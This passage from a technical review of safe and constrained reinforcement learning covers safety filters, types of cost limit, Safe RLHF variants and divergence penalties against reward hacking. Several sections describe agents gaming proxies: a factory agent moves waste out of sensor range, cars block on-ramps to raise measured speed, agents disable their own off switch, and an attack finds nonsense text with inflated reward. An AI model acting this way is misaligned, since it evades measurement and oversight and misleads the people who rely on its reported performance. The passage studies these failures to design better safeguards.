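| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Without the filter, the policy could hardly do the task at the two lower weights. At the two higher weights it could do the task, but it still broke the constraints, as did every other policy tested without the filter.

Gadipudi and colleagues found a similar dependence in groups of robots that had to cross paths without colliding. They trained three robots among four obstacles using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. After they removed the filter, 98.3% of episodes had a collision. They attribute this to the critic, which overvalues forbidden proposals, and to the training data, which contains almost no near-collisions because the filter prevents them.

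They address the first cause by learning only from the actions that the filter actually executed. This alone cut the collision rate to 8%. To address the second, they generate artificial near-collision states, compute the filter's action in each, and train the policy to imitate those actions. With this "distillation", the robots had no collisions. When they tested the policies on 16 robots, learning from executed actions alone led to a collision in every episode, compared with 7% of episodes for the full method and 2% for distillation alone. Distillation therefore seems to provide most of the safety.

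Under the safer policies, 93% of the robots reached their goals, compared with 100% under the policy that kept colliding. The obstacles account for much of this gap, because only about 95% of robots reached their goals even with the filter on.

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that small imitation errors do not accumulate if the robots control their speed. If a policy exceeds the permitted speed by at most ν, h never falls below −ν/α. In Problem A with α = 1, an agent that always moves 0.05 too fast would approach x = 1.05 and go no further. A margin larger than ν/α therefore prevents a violation.

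The opposite approach is to keep the filter permanently. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections.

Adding a filter only after training causes a different problem, because the nearest allowed action is not always the best one. Suppose the agent in Problem A also chooses a second number y and loses 10·(x − y)². Without a limit, it learns x = 2 and y = 2. A filter added later changes x to 1 but leaves y at 2, so the reward falls to −11. An agent that trained with the filter could learn y = 1 and earn −1.

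### Deadlock, chattering and errors in the model

Correcting each action separately can also leave a robot stuck. Suppose its goal lies behind a wide wall and it always proposes to move straight towards the goal. The filter removes the part of each movement that points into the wall. The robot slides along the wall to the point closest to the goal and stays there, although it could have gone around. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points, along with endless cycles and paths that run off to infinity. Gadipudi and colleagues add some sideways movement to the proposals in their distillation examples to avoid deadlock.

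Chattering occurs when a controller keeps pushing against the limit and the filter keeps pushing back. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how quickly the drone's commands changed. The rate was 16.4 for a policy trained without a filter or a penalty, and 7.5 for one trained with a filter and a penalty of weight 1. A policy trained without the filter but with a strong penalty for violations reached 3.2, so a penalty without filtering during training can also produce smooth behaviour.

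Errors in the filter's model are more serious, because an agent that always proposes too much takes full advantage of any error in its favour. Suppose the agent in Problem A can work in either of two rooms, and small errors in the model make the filter stop x at 0.95 in the first room and 1.05 in the second. The errors average to zero, but the reward is −1.10 in the first room and −0.90 in the second, so the agent learns to work in the second room, where it breaks the limit every time.

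Disturbances such as wind have a similar effect. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, under suitable conditions, a disturbed system stays within a somewhat larger version of the safe set. A designer who knows the size of the disturbance can compensate by shrinking the modelled set.

An accurate model does not guarantee success either. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) added a filter with an exact simulator to existing robot policies. The share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, but in one combination it reached only 63.4%, up from 40.4%.

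### When a filter is worth its costs

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter need not sacrifice performance, contrary to a common view. Such a filter intervenes only when an action would take the agent outside the largest set of states from which it can stay safe. The best policy behind this filter achieves as much reward as the best policy that is always safe, provided the filter stays in place after training. Problem A is consistent with this result, since even a proposal of 1,000 leads to x = 1, the constrained solution.

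The theorem assumes that the learning algorithm finds the best policy behind the filter. The pendulum results for A2C show that action aliasing can prevent this in practice.

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on two tasks with a simulated car. The first simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the attempt succeeded. Training with this filter caused no violations in five runs of each task, and the final return matched or exceeded that of CPO and unfiltered SAC. The second filter, which used a neural network to estimate safety, allowed some violations, though fewer than CPO or unfiltered SAC.

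The strongest reason to use a filter is that it prevents damage during training. In the simulated drone experiment, 0.22% of training steps broke a constraint with the filter and a correction penalty, compared with 67% for the best unfiltered version. The remaining violations occurred because the filter was allowed to break its limits in exchange for a penalty. The filter raised the final return by only 2%, so a designer who trains in a simulator, where crashes do no real damage, gains much less from it.

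The effect on training time is mixed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024) reports that training with a filter usually takes longer than training without one and adding it afterwards. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that each training step took about five times as long with the filter, but the drone needed only a tenth as many steps to reach 80% of its final return. On a real robot, where each step takes time and causes wear, the reduction in steps may matter more than the extra computation per step.

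Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew a real Crazyflie, a small drone, five times per policy with the filter on. They had trained the policies in simulation, so these flights tested the filter only in deployment. The best policy trained with the filter had an average return of 316, compared with 312 for one trained with a penalty for violations and 264 for one trained with neither. They set the filter's bound on prediction error at 0.05, although the largest error measured beforehand was 0.13. The smaller bound made it less cautious, but the filter's guarantee did not cover errors above 0.05.

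Gadipudi and colleagues also trained in simulation, then ran their distilled policies without a filter on three to five Crazyflie drones at a time. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without touching anything.

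## Limits on averages, on tails and on every state

A safety filter checks every action, whereas most of the multipliers, penalties and barriers in earlier sections acted on an expected total cost. These requirements differ even if the method that enforces them works perfectly. Let C be the total cost of one episode. A designer can require that

- the average of C is at most d (an expected-cost constraint)
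- C exceeds d with a probability of at most δ (a chance constraint)
- C averages at most d over the worst share α of episodes (a constraint on conditional value at risk, or CVaR)
- C is at most d in every episode, with probability one (an almost-sure constraint)
- each single step costs at most some threshold, in every state the agent visits (a state-wise constraint)

Wachi and colleagues review seven forms, which include all of these except CVaR. Some authors also use "state-wise" for a limit on the expected future cost from each state, the version that leads to multiplier networks.

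In Problem B, where the risky action earns 10 at a cost of 100 and the safe one earns 1 at no cost, the best policy depends heavily on the kind of limit:

| Limit | Share of risky actions | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 25 | 25% | 3.25 |
| Cost above 25 in at most 5% of episodes | 5% | 1.45 |
| Average cost of the worst tenth at most 25 | 2.5% | 1.225 |
| Cost at most 25 in every episode | 0% | 1 |
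| Cost at most 25 at every step | 0% | 1 |

For the CVaR row, suppose the agent takes the risky action in 2.5% of episodes. The worst tenth of episodes then consists of this 2.5%, which cost 100 each, and another 7.5% that cost nothing, so its average is 25. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the standard formula, which with α as the share of worst cases becomes

CVaR = minimum over ν of [ν + E[max(0, C − ν)]/α]

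The best ν is the cost at which the worst share begins, here 0. An algorithm can adjust ν together with the policy.

A policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the expected-cost limit, because the average cost over all episodes cannot be higher than the average over the worst tenth. Its cost also exceeds 25 in fewer than a tenth of episodes. But a policy can meet an expected-cost limit without meeting a chance constraint, and vice versa.

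### How each limit can fail

A limit on expected cost lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones, even when only the starting position is random. Sootla and colleagues built a double-pendulum task in which better performance also raises the safety cost. Agents trained with two methods that limit the average cost favoured performance from some starting positions and safety from others. The average met the limit, but some episodes resembled those of an unconstrained agent.

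A chance constraint limits how often episodes exceed the threshold, but not by how much. Suppose Problem B also has a reckless action with a reward of 50 and a cost of 10,000. Under the 5% cap, the best policy takes the reckless action in 5% of episodes, for an expected reward of 3.45 and an expected cost of 500. A worse violation uses up no more of the 5% than a mild one, so the agent uses its whole allowance on the action with the highest reward. Under the expected-cost and CVaR limits, the best policy never takes the reckless action, because the risky action earns far more reward per unit of cost.

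Chance constraints are also hard to optimize directly, and Wachi and colleagues note that most work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. One approximation limits the expected number of steps in unsafe states, which is never smaller than the probability of entering one. This limit can be very cautious. If a robot that enters an unsafe area usually stays there for 20 steps, a limit of 0.05 expected unsafe steps allows it to enter in only about 0.25% of episodes.

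CVaR's weakness is that it depends on rare events, which makes it hard to estimate. Over 100 episodes, the policy in the CVaR row takes the risky action 2.5 times on average, and each time adds 10 to the estimated CVaR. The estimate has a standard deviation of about 16, compared with a limit of 25, and it is zero in about 8% of such sets of 100 episodes because no risky action occurred. Under the expected-cost limit, the estimated average had a standard deviation of 4.3. Estimating CVaR that precisely would take 13 times as many episodes.

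An almost-sure constraint can rule out every policy. If the safe action in Problem B had a cost of 30 once in a million episodes, no policy could satisfy the constraint, even though the action's expected cost would be practically zero. The designer would have to raise the limit or accept a small probability of exceeding it.

State-wise limits suit requirements such as a speed limit, which may change along the route. But they do not cap the total, so an agent that may spend 25 at every step can spend 25,000 in 1,000 steps.

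Expected cost remains popular partly because it is convenient. Wachi and colleagues explain that if reward and cost use the same discount factor, the expected total of reward plus λ times cost equals the expected total reward plus λ times the expected total cost. A learner can therefore add λ times the cost to the reward at each step and treat the sum as an ordinary reward. Cost in the worst tenth of episodes can't be added step by step in this way, because whether a step belongs to that tenth depends on the rest of the episode.

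### Showing the agent its remaining budget

Suppose an episode of Problem B has ten decisions, the risky action has a cost of 10 each time, and the total cost may not exceed 25. If the agent cannot tell the decisions apart, it must use the same probability for each. Any positive probability can lead to three or more risky actions, so the only policy certain to stay within the limit never takes one, for a total reward of 10. An agent that sees its total cost so far can take the risky action twice and then avoid it, for a total reward of 28.

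With a limit of 25 on the expected total, the agent that cannot tell the decisions apart would take the risky action a quarter of the time. It would earn 32.5 but exceed 25 in about 47% of episodes. Ensuring that no episode exceeds 25 therefore reduces the reward by 4.5 units if the agent can see its budget, and by 22.5 if it cannot.

Sauté RL, the method of Sootla and colleagues, adds the remaining budget to the agent's state. The budget starts at d and falls by the cost of each step. The agent receives its normal reward until the budget becomes negative, and then receives a large penalty n at every step instead. Costs cannot be negative in this setting, so an overspent budget never recovers, and staying within the budget at every step is the same as staying within it overall. The method changes only the environment, so the designer can use any standard learning algorithm.

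If the penalty is infinite and some policy has a finite score, the best policy satisfies the limit with probability one. In practice, training needs a finite n, which weakens the guarantee. For example, a total penalty of 200 does not deter an agent from a shortcut that gains 1 unit of reward and breaks the budget once in 1,000 episodes. On the double pendulum, raising n to 100 reduced the number of episodes over the budget, but values of 10,000 and above increased it. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems.

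The Sauté paper reports tests of each method over five training runs, with 100 episodes per run. On a simpler pendulum task, all the Sauté versions stayed within the budget in every test episode, while the methods that limit the average did not. The paper describes the Sauté policies as safe with probability one, but 500 episodes without a violation cannot rule out a violation rate of up to about 0.6%. On a more complex navigation task, a few Sauté episodes broke the limit. In a few others, the agent seemed to put safety ahead of the task, which lowered average performance.

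The extra state matters most when episodes use up their budgets at different rates. Without it, the agent on the double pendulum left much of its budget unused and performed much worse. Removing it did little harm on the simpler pendulum, where every episode started near the same position, so the time roughly indicated how much of the budget the agent had used.

An agent that sees its budget can also adapt to a new one. Policies trained with budgets between 5 and 100 worked well at 40 and 80 without retraining.

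Sootla and colleagues also tried using a CVaR limit to approximate a constraint that holds with certainty, but a significant number of episodes still exceeded the budget. They set α to 0.01, which under the formula printed in their paper covers the worst 99% of episodes rather than the worst 1%. If their code used the same convention, the test provides little evidence about strict CVaR limits.

Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training. A follow-up paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), proposes reducing them by adjusting the initial budget as training progresses.

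### Other penalties on the same state

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) also adds the accumulated cost to the state, and shows that the shape of the penalty determines the kind of limit. An infinite penalty enforces the budget in every episode. A fixed penalty for each episode that exceeds the budget corresponds to a chance constraint. A penalty proportional to the excess corresponds to a limit on the average excess, which the paper calls CVaR, though CVaR is usually defined differently.

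However, the theorems for finite penalties guarantee only that the policy is optimal for some limit on the probability or the average excess, and that limit depends on the size of the penalty. The designer chooses the penalty and finds out the limit afterwards, as with a fixed weight. In Problem B, no penalty makes the policy that takes the risky action 5% of the time the only optimal one.

A September 2026 paper uses the extra state without making the limit stricter. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, consider an agent that runs continuously under a limit on its long-run average cost. The extra state z adds up past violations and subtracts past surpluses. At each step, the agent receives its reward plus Φ(old z) − Φ(new z), where

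- Φ(z) = 0 if z is zero or negative
- Φ(z) = Λz²/(2W) if z is between 0 and W
- Φ(z) = Λ(z − W/2) if z is above W

The constant Λ sets the strength of the penalty, and W sets the point where it becomes linear. The slope of Φ acts like a multiplier that grows with accumulated violations until it reaches Λ. Unlike with an ordinary multiplier, the reward function stays fixed, and the agent can plan for the rising slope because it observes z.

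Over a whole run, the added terms sum to −Φ(final z), so only the final balance matters. An agent with a surplus can break the limit without penalty until it uses up the surplus.

The advantage is faster learning. Over T steps, the total violation and loss of reward grow no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors, compared with T^(2/3) for earlier methods that were practical to compute under the same broad assumptions. Ignoring constants, the average violation per step over a million steps would be about 0.001 instead of 0.01. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and the designer must know how much slack some policy can achieve.

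### Average harm in language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a separate cost model trained on human judgments of harm. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

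"Safe RLHF" first requires every answer to have a harm score of at most zero. Because this is difficult to guarantee for every possible answer with reinforcement learning, the paper limits the average score instead and enforces that limit with an adaptive multiplier. Alpaca-7B was trained in three rounds, with prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers added from the second round. According to human labels, the share of harmful answers fell from 53% to 2.45%. A limit on the average can therefore coincide with a low rate of harm, but it does not guarantee one.

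In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this weakness of limits on averages "safety compensation". If a model's answers to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero although the second answer is harmful.

Negative scores make this problem worse. If every harmless answer scored exactly zero, an average limit of zero would allow no harmful answers. With negative scores, a model can offset a harmful answer by making an already harmless one more cautious.

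Their method, RePO, penalizes only the positive part of each answer's cost. In each training batch, all answers count towards helpfulness, and harmful ones also incur a penalty of weight λ. This weight grows with the average positive cost and never falls, so Peng and colleagues cap it. If a model always produced a few harmful answers, λ would eventually reach the cap, and RePO would then be a violation penalty of fixed strength, applied to each answer separately.

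They compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models:

| Model | Training | Average cost | Harmful answers, by cost model | Unsafe answers, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Before | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
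| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

On Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF kept the average well below zero, but nearly a quarter of the answers were harmful. Part of RePO's advantage there may come from its lower average, which Safe RLHF might also have reached with a stricter limit. The Alpaca-7B results are better evidence for the per-answer penalty, because the two methods' averages are close and RePO had less than half as many harmful answers as Safe RLHF. RePO also slightly improved helpfulness on both models, while Safe RLHF reduced it.

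This test used the same cost model that guided the training, which may make both methods look better than they are. GPT-4 classified far more answers as unsafe, though mostly on different prompts.

### Newer methods and the return of offsetting

Many later methods still limit the average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) replaces the multiplier with a penalty for violating the limit on average cost. Its classifier scores harm from 0 to 1, so a very cautious answer can offset much less harm in other answers than under Safe RLHF. Pandit and colleagues reject limits on individual answers because a constraint on the worst possible answer would make training brittle. RePO avoids this difficulty by averaging the positive costs instead of using only the largest.

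*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a method that tests each candidate model on separate data and returns "No Solution Found" if it cannot confirm that the model is safe. With a 95% guarantee, the method has at most a 5% chance of returning a model whose average harm exceeds the limit. The returned model can still give many harmful answers, because the limit applies only to the average.

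*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the average-cost constraint standard. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) moves the trade-off to when the model generates an answer, but describes the same average limit.

SafeDPO learns from pairs of answers, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe instead of given a numerical harm score. As *BSO* (2026) explains, SafeDPO swaps the labels "preferred" and "rejected" whenever people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. A very safe answer to one prompt then cannot compensate for an unsafe answer to another, but the method also sets no explicit limit on the rate of harm.

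In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) constrain the whole distribution of costs. Their method, RAD, sorts the new model's answers by cost, does the same for a reference model's answers, and compares answers of the same rank. It adds up the improvements and requires the total to be at least κ, which they set to 10. A designer can give more weight to the most harmful ranks.

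Without such weights, this constraint is looser than a limit on the average. Suppose half of the reference model's answers have a cost of −5 and half have a cost of 5, while the new model's answers have costs of −30 and 15. The better half improves by 25, which contributes 12.5 to the total. RAD doesn't count the increase in harm in the worse half, so the new model passes. Its average cost is −7.5, so it would fail the matching Safe RLHF limit of −10. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if no rank gets worse, and they expect such losses to shrink towards zero as training converges.

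The results on a 3-billion-parameter model fit this analysis. According to the cost model, 93% of Safe RLHF's answers were safe, compared with 92% for unweighted RAD and 88% for a version that considers little more than a single rank. The version with CVaR weights, which count only the most harmful ranks, reached 97%, but its answers had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF's and were less helpful. On a separate set of adversarial prompts, another language model judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

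RAD also pools the answers to all prompts before sorting them, so a model could become more harmful on medical questions and safer on legal ones without changing the sorted list. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that applies CVaR to each prompt separately, but that method improves the reward of the worst answers and does not limit harm. A per-prompt CVaR limit on harm would need many sampled answers for each prompt, and RAD sampled only two, which is too few to estimate the worst tenth.

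## Harm the constraint does not measure

Every limit in the previous section applies to a recorded cost. If the cost function leaves out some harm, a policy can meet even an almost-sure limit and still cause that harm.

A gap between measured cost and true harm can come from how the cost function counts. Suppose a robot has to cross a hazard 10 units wide, and the cost function adds 1 for each time step inside it. The crossing costs 10 at a speed of 1 and 5 at a speed of 2, so a limit of 5 forces the robot to move at a speed of at least 2. But a collision at twice the speed has four times the energy. If the harm per step grows with the square of the speed, doubling the speed from 1 to 2 raises the true harm from 10 to 20 while the measured cost falls from 10 to 5. Counting cost per unit of distance would remove this incentive to speed up.

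The way a constraint is enforced can also create a loophole. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes training in which a violation raises a termination probability δ, and the robot receives only a share 1 − δ of its reward. That reward includes penalties for power use and jerky movement, so they shrink too. At δ = 0.9, a power penalty of 2 counts as 0.2, and at δ = 1 the robot can waste any amount of power without penalty. To fix this, the paper replaces these penalties with bounded positive rewards for economical movement, which the robot loses during a violation.

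### Moving harm instead of avoiding it

Suppose an agent runs a factory that releases 10 units of waste into a river. The agent loses 5 reward for each unit it avoids and 3 for each unit it moves to a site without sensors. The cost function counts only the waste in the river.

| Form | Setting | Left in the river | Moved | Avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | c = 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed weight | c = 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
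| Violation penalty (absolute value) | Limit 4, ρ = 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Adaptive multiplier, if it settles | Limit 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Barrier | Limit 4, μ = 1 | 3.67 | 6.33 | 0 |
| Projection | Limit 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The factory produces 10 units of waste in every row. At a weight of 2, the agent loses less by accepting the penalty than by moving the waste, so all of it stays where the designer can measure it. At a weight of 4, the agent moves all of it out of the designer's measurements. A multiplier rises to 3, where moving the waste becomes worthwhile, and stops there because the measured violation disappears. A higher penalty would not help, since the agent would still lose less by moving a unit of waste than by avoiding it. A safety margin makes the problem slightly worse, because the agent meets each extra unit of margin by moving another unit of waste.

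The multiplier does provide a clue. If the designer knows that avoiding a unit reduces reward by about 5, a multiplier that settles at 3 suggests that the agent has found a way to lower the reading with less loss of reward. Once the designer adds the second site to the cost function, the multiplier rises to 5 and the agent avoids 6 units. A fixed weight of 4 would now leave all 10 units in place.

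*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a similar displacement in a traffic simulation. The reward for a few self-driving cars was the average speed of all vehicles. These cars learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the vehicles behind them stood still. The true score, based on total commute time, was about 25 times worse than under an ordinary driving policy.

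### Objectives that omit something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that omitting a single valued attribute from an agent's objective can make optimization harmful. In the paper's model, people's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, but shared resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another. The agent's objective rises with only some of these attributes, and the agent maximizes it within the resource limit.

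The theorem has two conditions:

- For every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.
- An omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Then, for any level u, however low, utility eventually falls to u or below. This holds for every choice of included attributes and every optimization algorithm.

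For example, suppose utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), the sum x + y cannot exceed 0, and the agent maximizes x alone. It starts at x = y = 0, where utility is −2, and raises x by lowering y. Utility falls to about −20 at x = 3 and about −22,000 at x = 10. If y cannot fall below −1, the second condition fails for very low u, and utility falls no lower than about −3.1. If utility is simply x + y, the first condition fails, and the agent does no net harm because every unit it takes from y adds a unit to x.

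Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse. If the first condition fails, an agent can push at least one incomplete objective to its highest value while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. This does not guarantee safety, since other incomplete objectives may still cause harm.

Limits on known harms do not change the basic argument. They stop the agent from sacrificing the attributes they cover, but it can still sacrifice any attribute that neither the objective nor the limits include.

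The damage may also appear late. In one of the paper's examples, a recommender system's utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of these attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and the system maximizes only the first two. Utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero. A designer who checked only the early results would conclude that the objective was working.

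### Penalties for side effects

If an agent could leave unchanged every attribute that its objective omits, increasing a suitably chosen objective would increase utility. But nobody can list all these attributes, so side-effect penalties discourage any change. They subtract β·d from the reward, where d is the distance between the current state and some baseline state, and β is the weight of the penalty.

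Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show that each choice of baseline can create a new problem:

| Baseline | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent prevents changes that others cause | It takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work | It earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then puts it back to break |
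| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent pays nothing for harm that inaction would also cause | It spills coffee in a car that would crash if the driver did nothing |

They tested the first two problems in small grid worlds, averaging over 20 runs and choosing the best of eight penalty strengths. A score of 1 meant ideal behaviour and 0 meant the harmful behaviour. In both worlds, some penalties caused the harm themselves. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world, but two of the three distance measures lowered the score to 0 with the starting-state baseline. In the vase world, the score was 0.98 without a penalty, and several penalties with the "never acted" baseline lowered it to 0. The third baseline avoided both problems, but it needs a forecast of delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt.

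The distance measure d also matters. If it depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, breaking one vase brings the same penalty as breaking a hundred, as with a yes/no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which instead averages how much harder it has become to reach each possible state. With the "never acted" baseline, however, agents penalized only for lost options disabled their own off switch. Penalizing gained options too prevented this but can also discourage useful changes.

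Choosing β can be just as difficult. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports tests in a grid game with living patterns that agents should not disturb. When the task was to remove certain patterns, the exact penalty strength made little difference below about 0.35. Above that, performance fell first, and safety improved only after the agent had largely stopped doing the task. When the task was to create patterns, every agent scored worse than one that did nothing. In a navigation task, agents did not reliably learn to avoid the fragile patterns at any penalty strength.

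*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed β with one that adjusts during operation, and proves guarantees on the rate of violations. This addresses the tuning problem, but the guarantees still depend on how the designer defines a violation. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the effects of actions when evaluating language-model agents, and much less when training them.

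### Limits on drift from a reference model

Language-model training also has a general limit on change. In RLHF, the reward comes from a model that only approximates human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and found that optimizing a proxy for it too far can lower true quality.

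The usual precaution is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this training:

maximize E[r] − β·KL, where KL is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the new model's answers y

The coefficient β sets the weight on drift. It is normally fixed, but some developers adjust it to keep the divergence near a target. The penalty measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and developers use it because they hope the reward model is accurate near that point.

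With this penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that when two outputs have the same reference probability, the proxy reward alone determines which one the policy produces more often. If β is 1 and the reward model gives the worse output a score 2 points higher, the best policy produces it about seven times as often as the better one.

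The damage can be much larger if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, but have no more true utility than that model.

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy could produce answers with errors above one million in 0.01% of cases and otherwise behave normally. This would raise the average reward by at least 100, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.003. The divergence is so small because it grows with the logarithm of the change in probability, and very few answers are affected. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), the same gain would require a divergence of at least 95.

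Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit if quality has no upper bound and the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. They consider independence unlikely in practice.

They then tested two open reward models and found rewards that mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its answers would gain only about 0.02 in reward, too little to justify a divergence of 13.35. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later attack called TOMPA did find nonsensical text with abnormally high rewards. Light tails on ordinary text therefore do not rule out extreme errors that an optimizer could find.

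### What other divergences change

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio minus 1, whereas KL averages the ratio's logarithm. If an answer becomes 1,000 times as likely, its ratio contributes 999 to the average, compared with 6.9 under KL. In the example with the 1/t³ tail, any policy that gains 100 in reward has a chi-squared divergence of at least 13,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues use this divergence to bound the gain in true reward. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

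true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. At χ² = 4 the bound is negative, so the policy may be worse than the reference.

They also changed what the penalty measures. The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions, but small changes in action can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step led to dangerous glucose levels. They therefore compared how often each policy reaches each combination of state and action. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method:

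| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, states and actions | Chi-squared, states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |

On glucose control, nearly all the improvement came from including states in the measurement, and the choice of divergence made little difference. For a chatbot, where measurements with and without states coincide, chi-squared reached 16.94 and KL 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs.

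Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reach the same divergence by considering the limits of the training data. If a new model gives some answer 1,000 times as often as the model that supplied the data, the data contain very few examples of that answer relative to how often the new model gives it. They prove that their method competes with any policy that the data cover well. Standard KL-based methods can need data that cover every candidate policy.

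Zhang and colleagues study Rényi divergences, a family that includes a logarithmic version of chi-squared and, as a limiting case, KL. They prove that a constraint on Rényi divergence bounds the gain in proxy reward for many heavy-tailed distributions, though not for power laws such as 1/t³.

In one set of experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on rewards made artificially heavy-tailed by raising the proxy scores to powers of 6, 8 and 10. A stronger reward model scored the results. These scores rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties. However, all versions used the same penalty coefficient β, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so part of the improvement may come from a stricter penalty.

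None of these divergences corrects the reward model's ranking. According to *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), the optimal policy for a class of divergences still sets each answer's probability from its reference probability and its reward. If two answers have the same reference probability, the one with the higher proxy score will be at least as likely as the other.

Changing the reward model can limit its errors more directly. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses a reward between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that people would prefer an answer to a reference answer. Coste et al. (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that combining several reward models cautiously, with a small KL penalty, prevented over-optimization without reducing performance.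 Combining models works less well if they share errors.

A limit on drift can also be too strict. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) argues that limits on the probability of each token restrict the model too much and reduce its performance. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines periodically replacing the reference model with the current one. In theory, training in k stages with penalty weight β has the same optimum as a single stage with weight β/k. In the experiments, the staged version reached a significantly higher true reward, so the result depends on the path of training as well as the formula.

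### Constraints on several reward models

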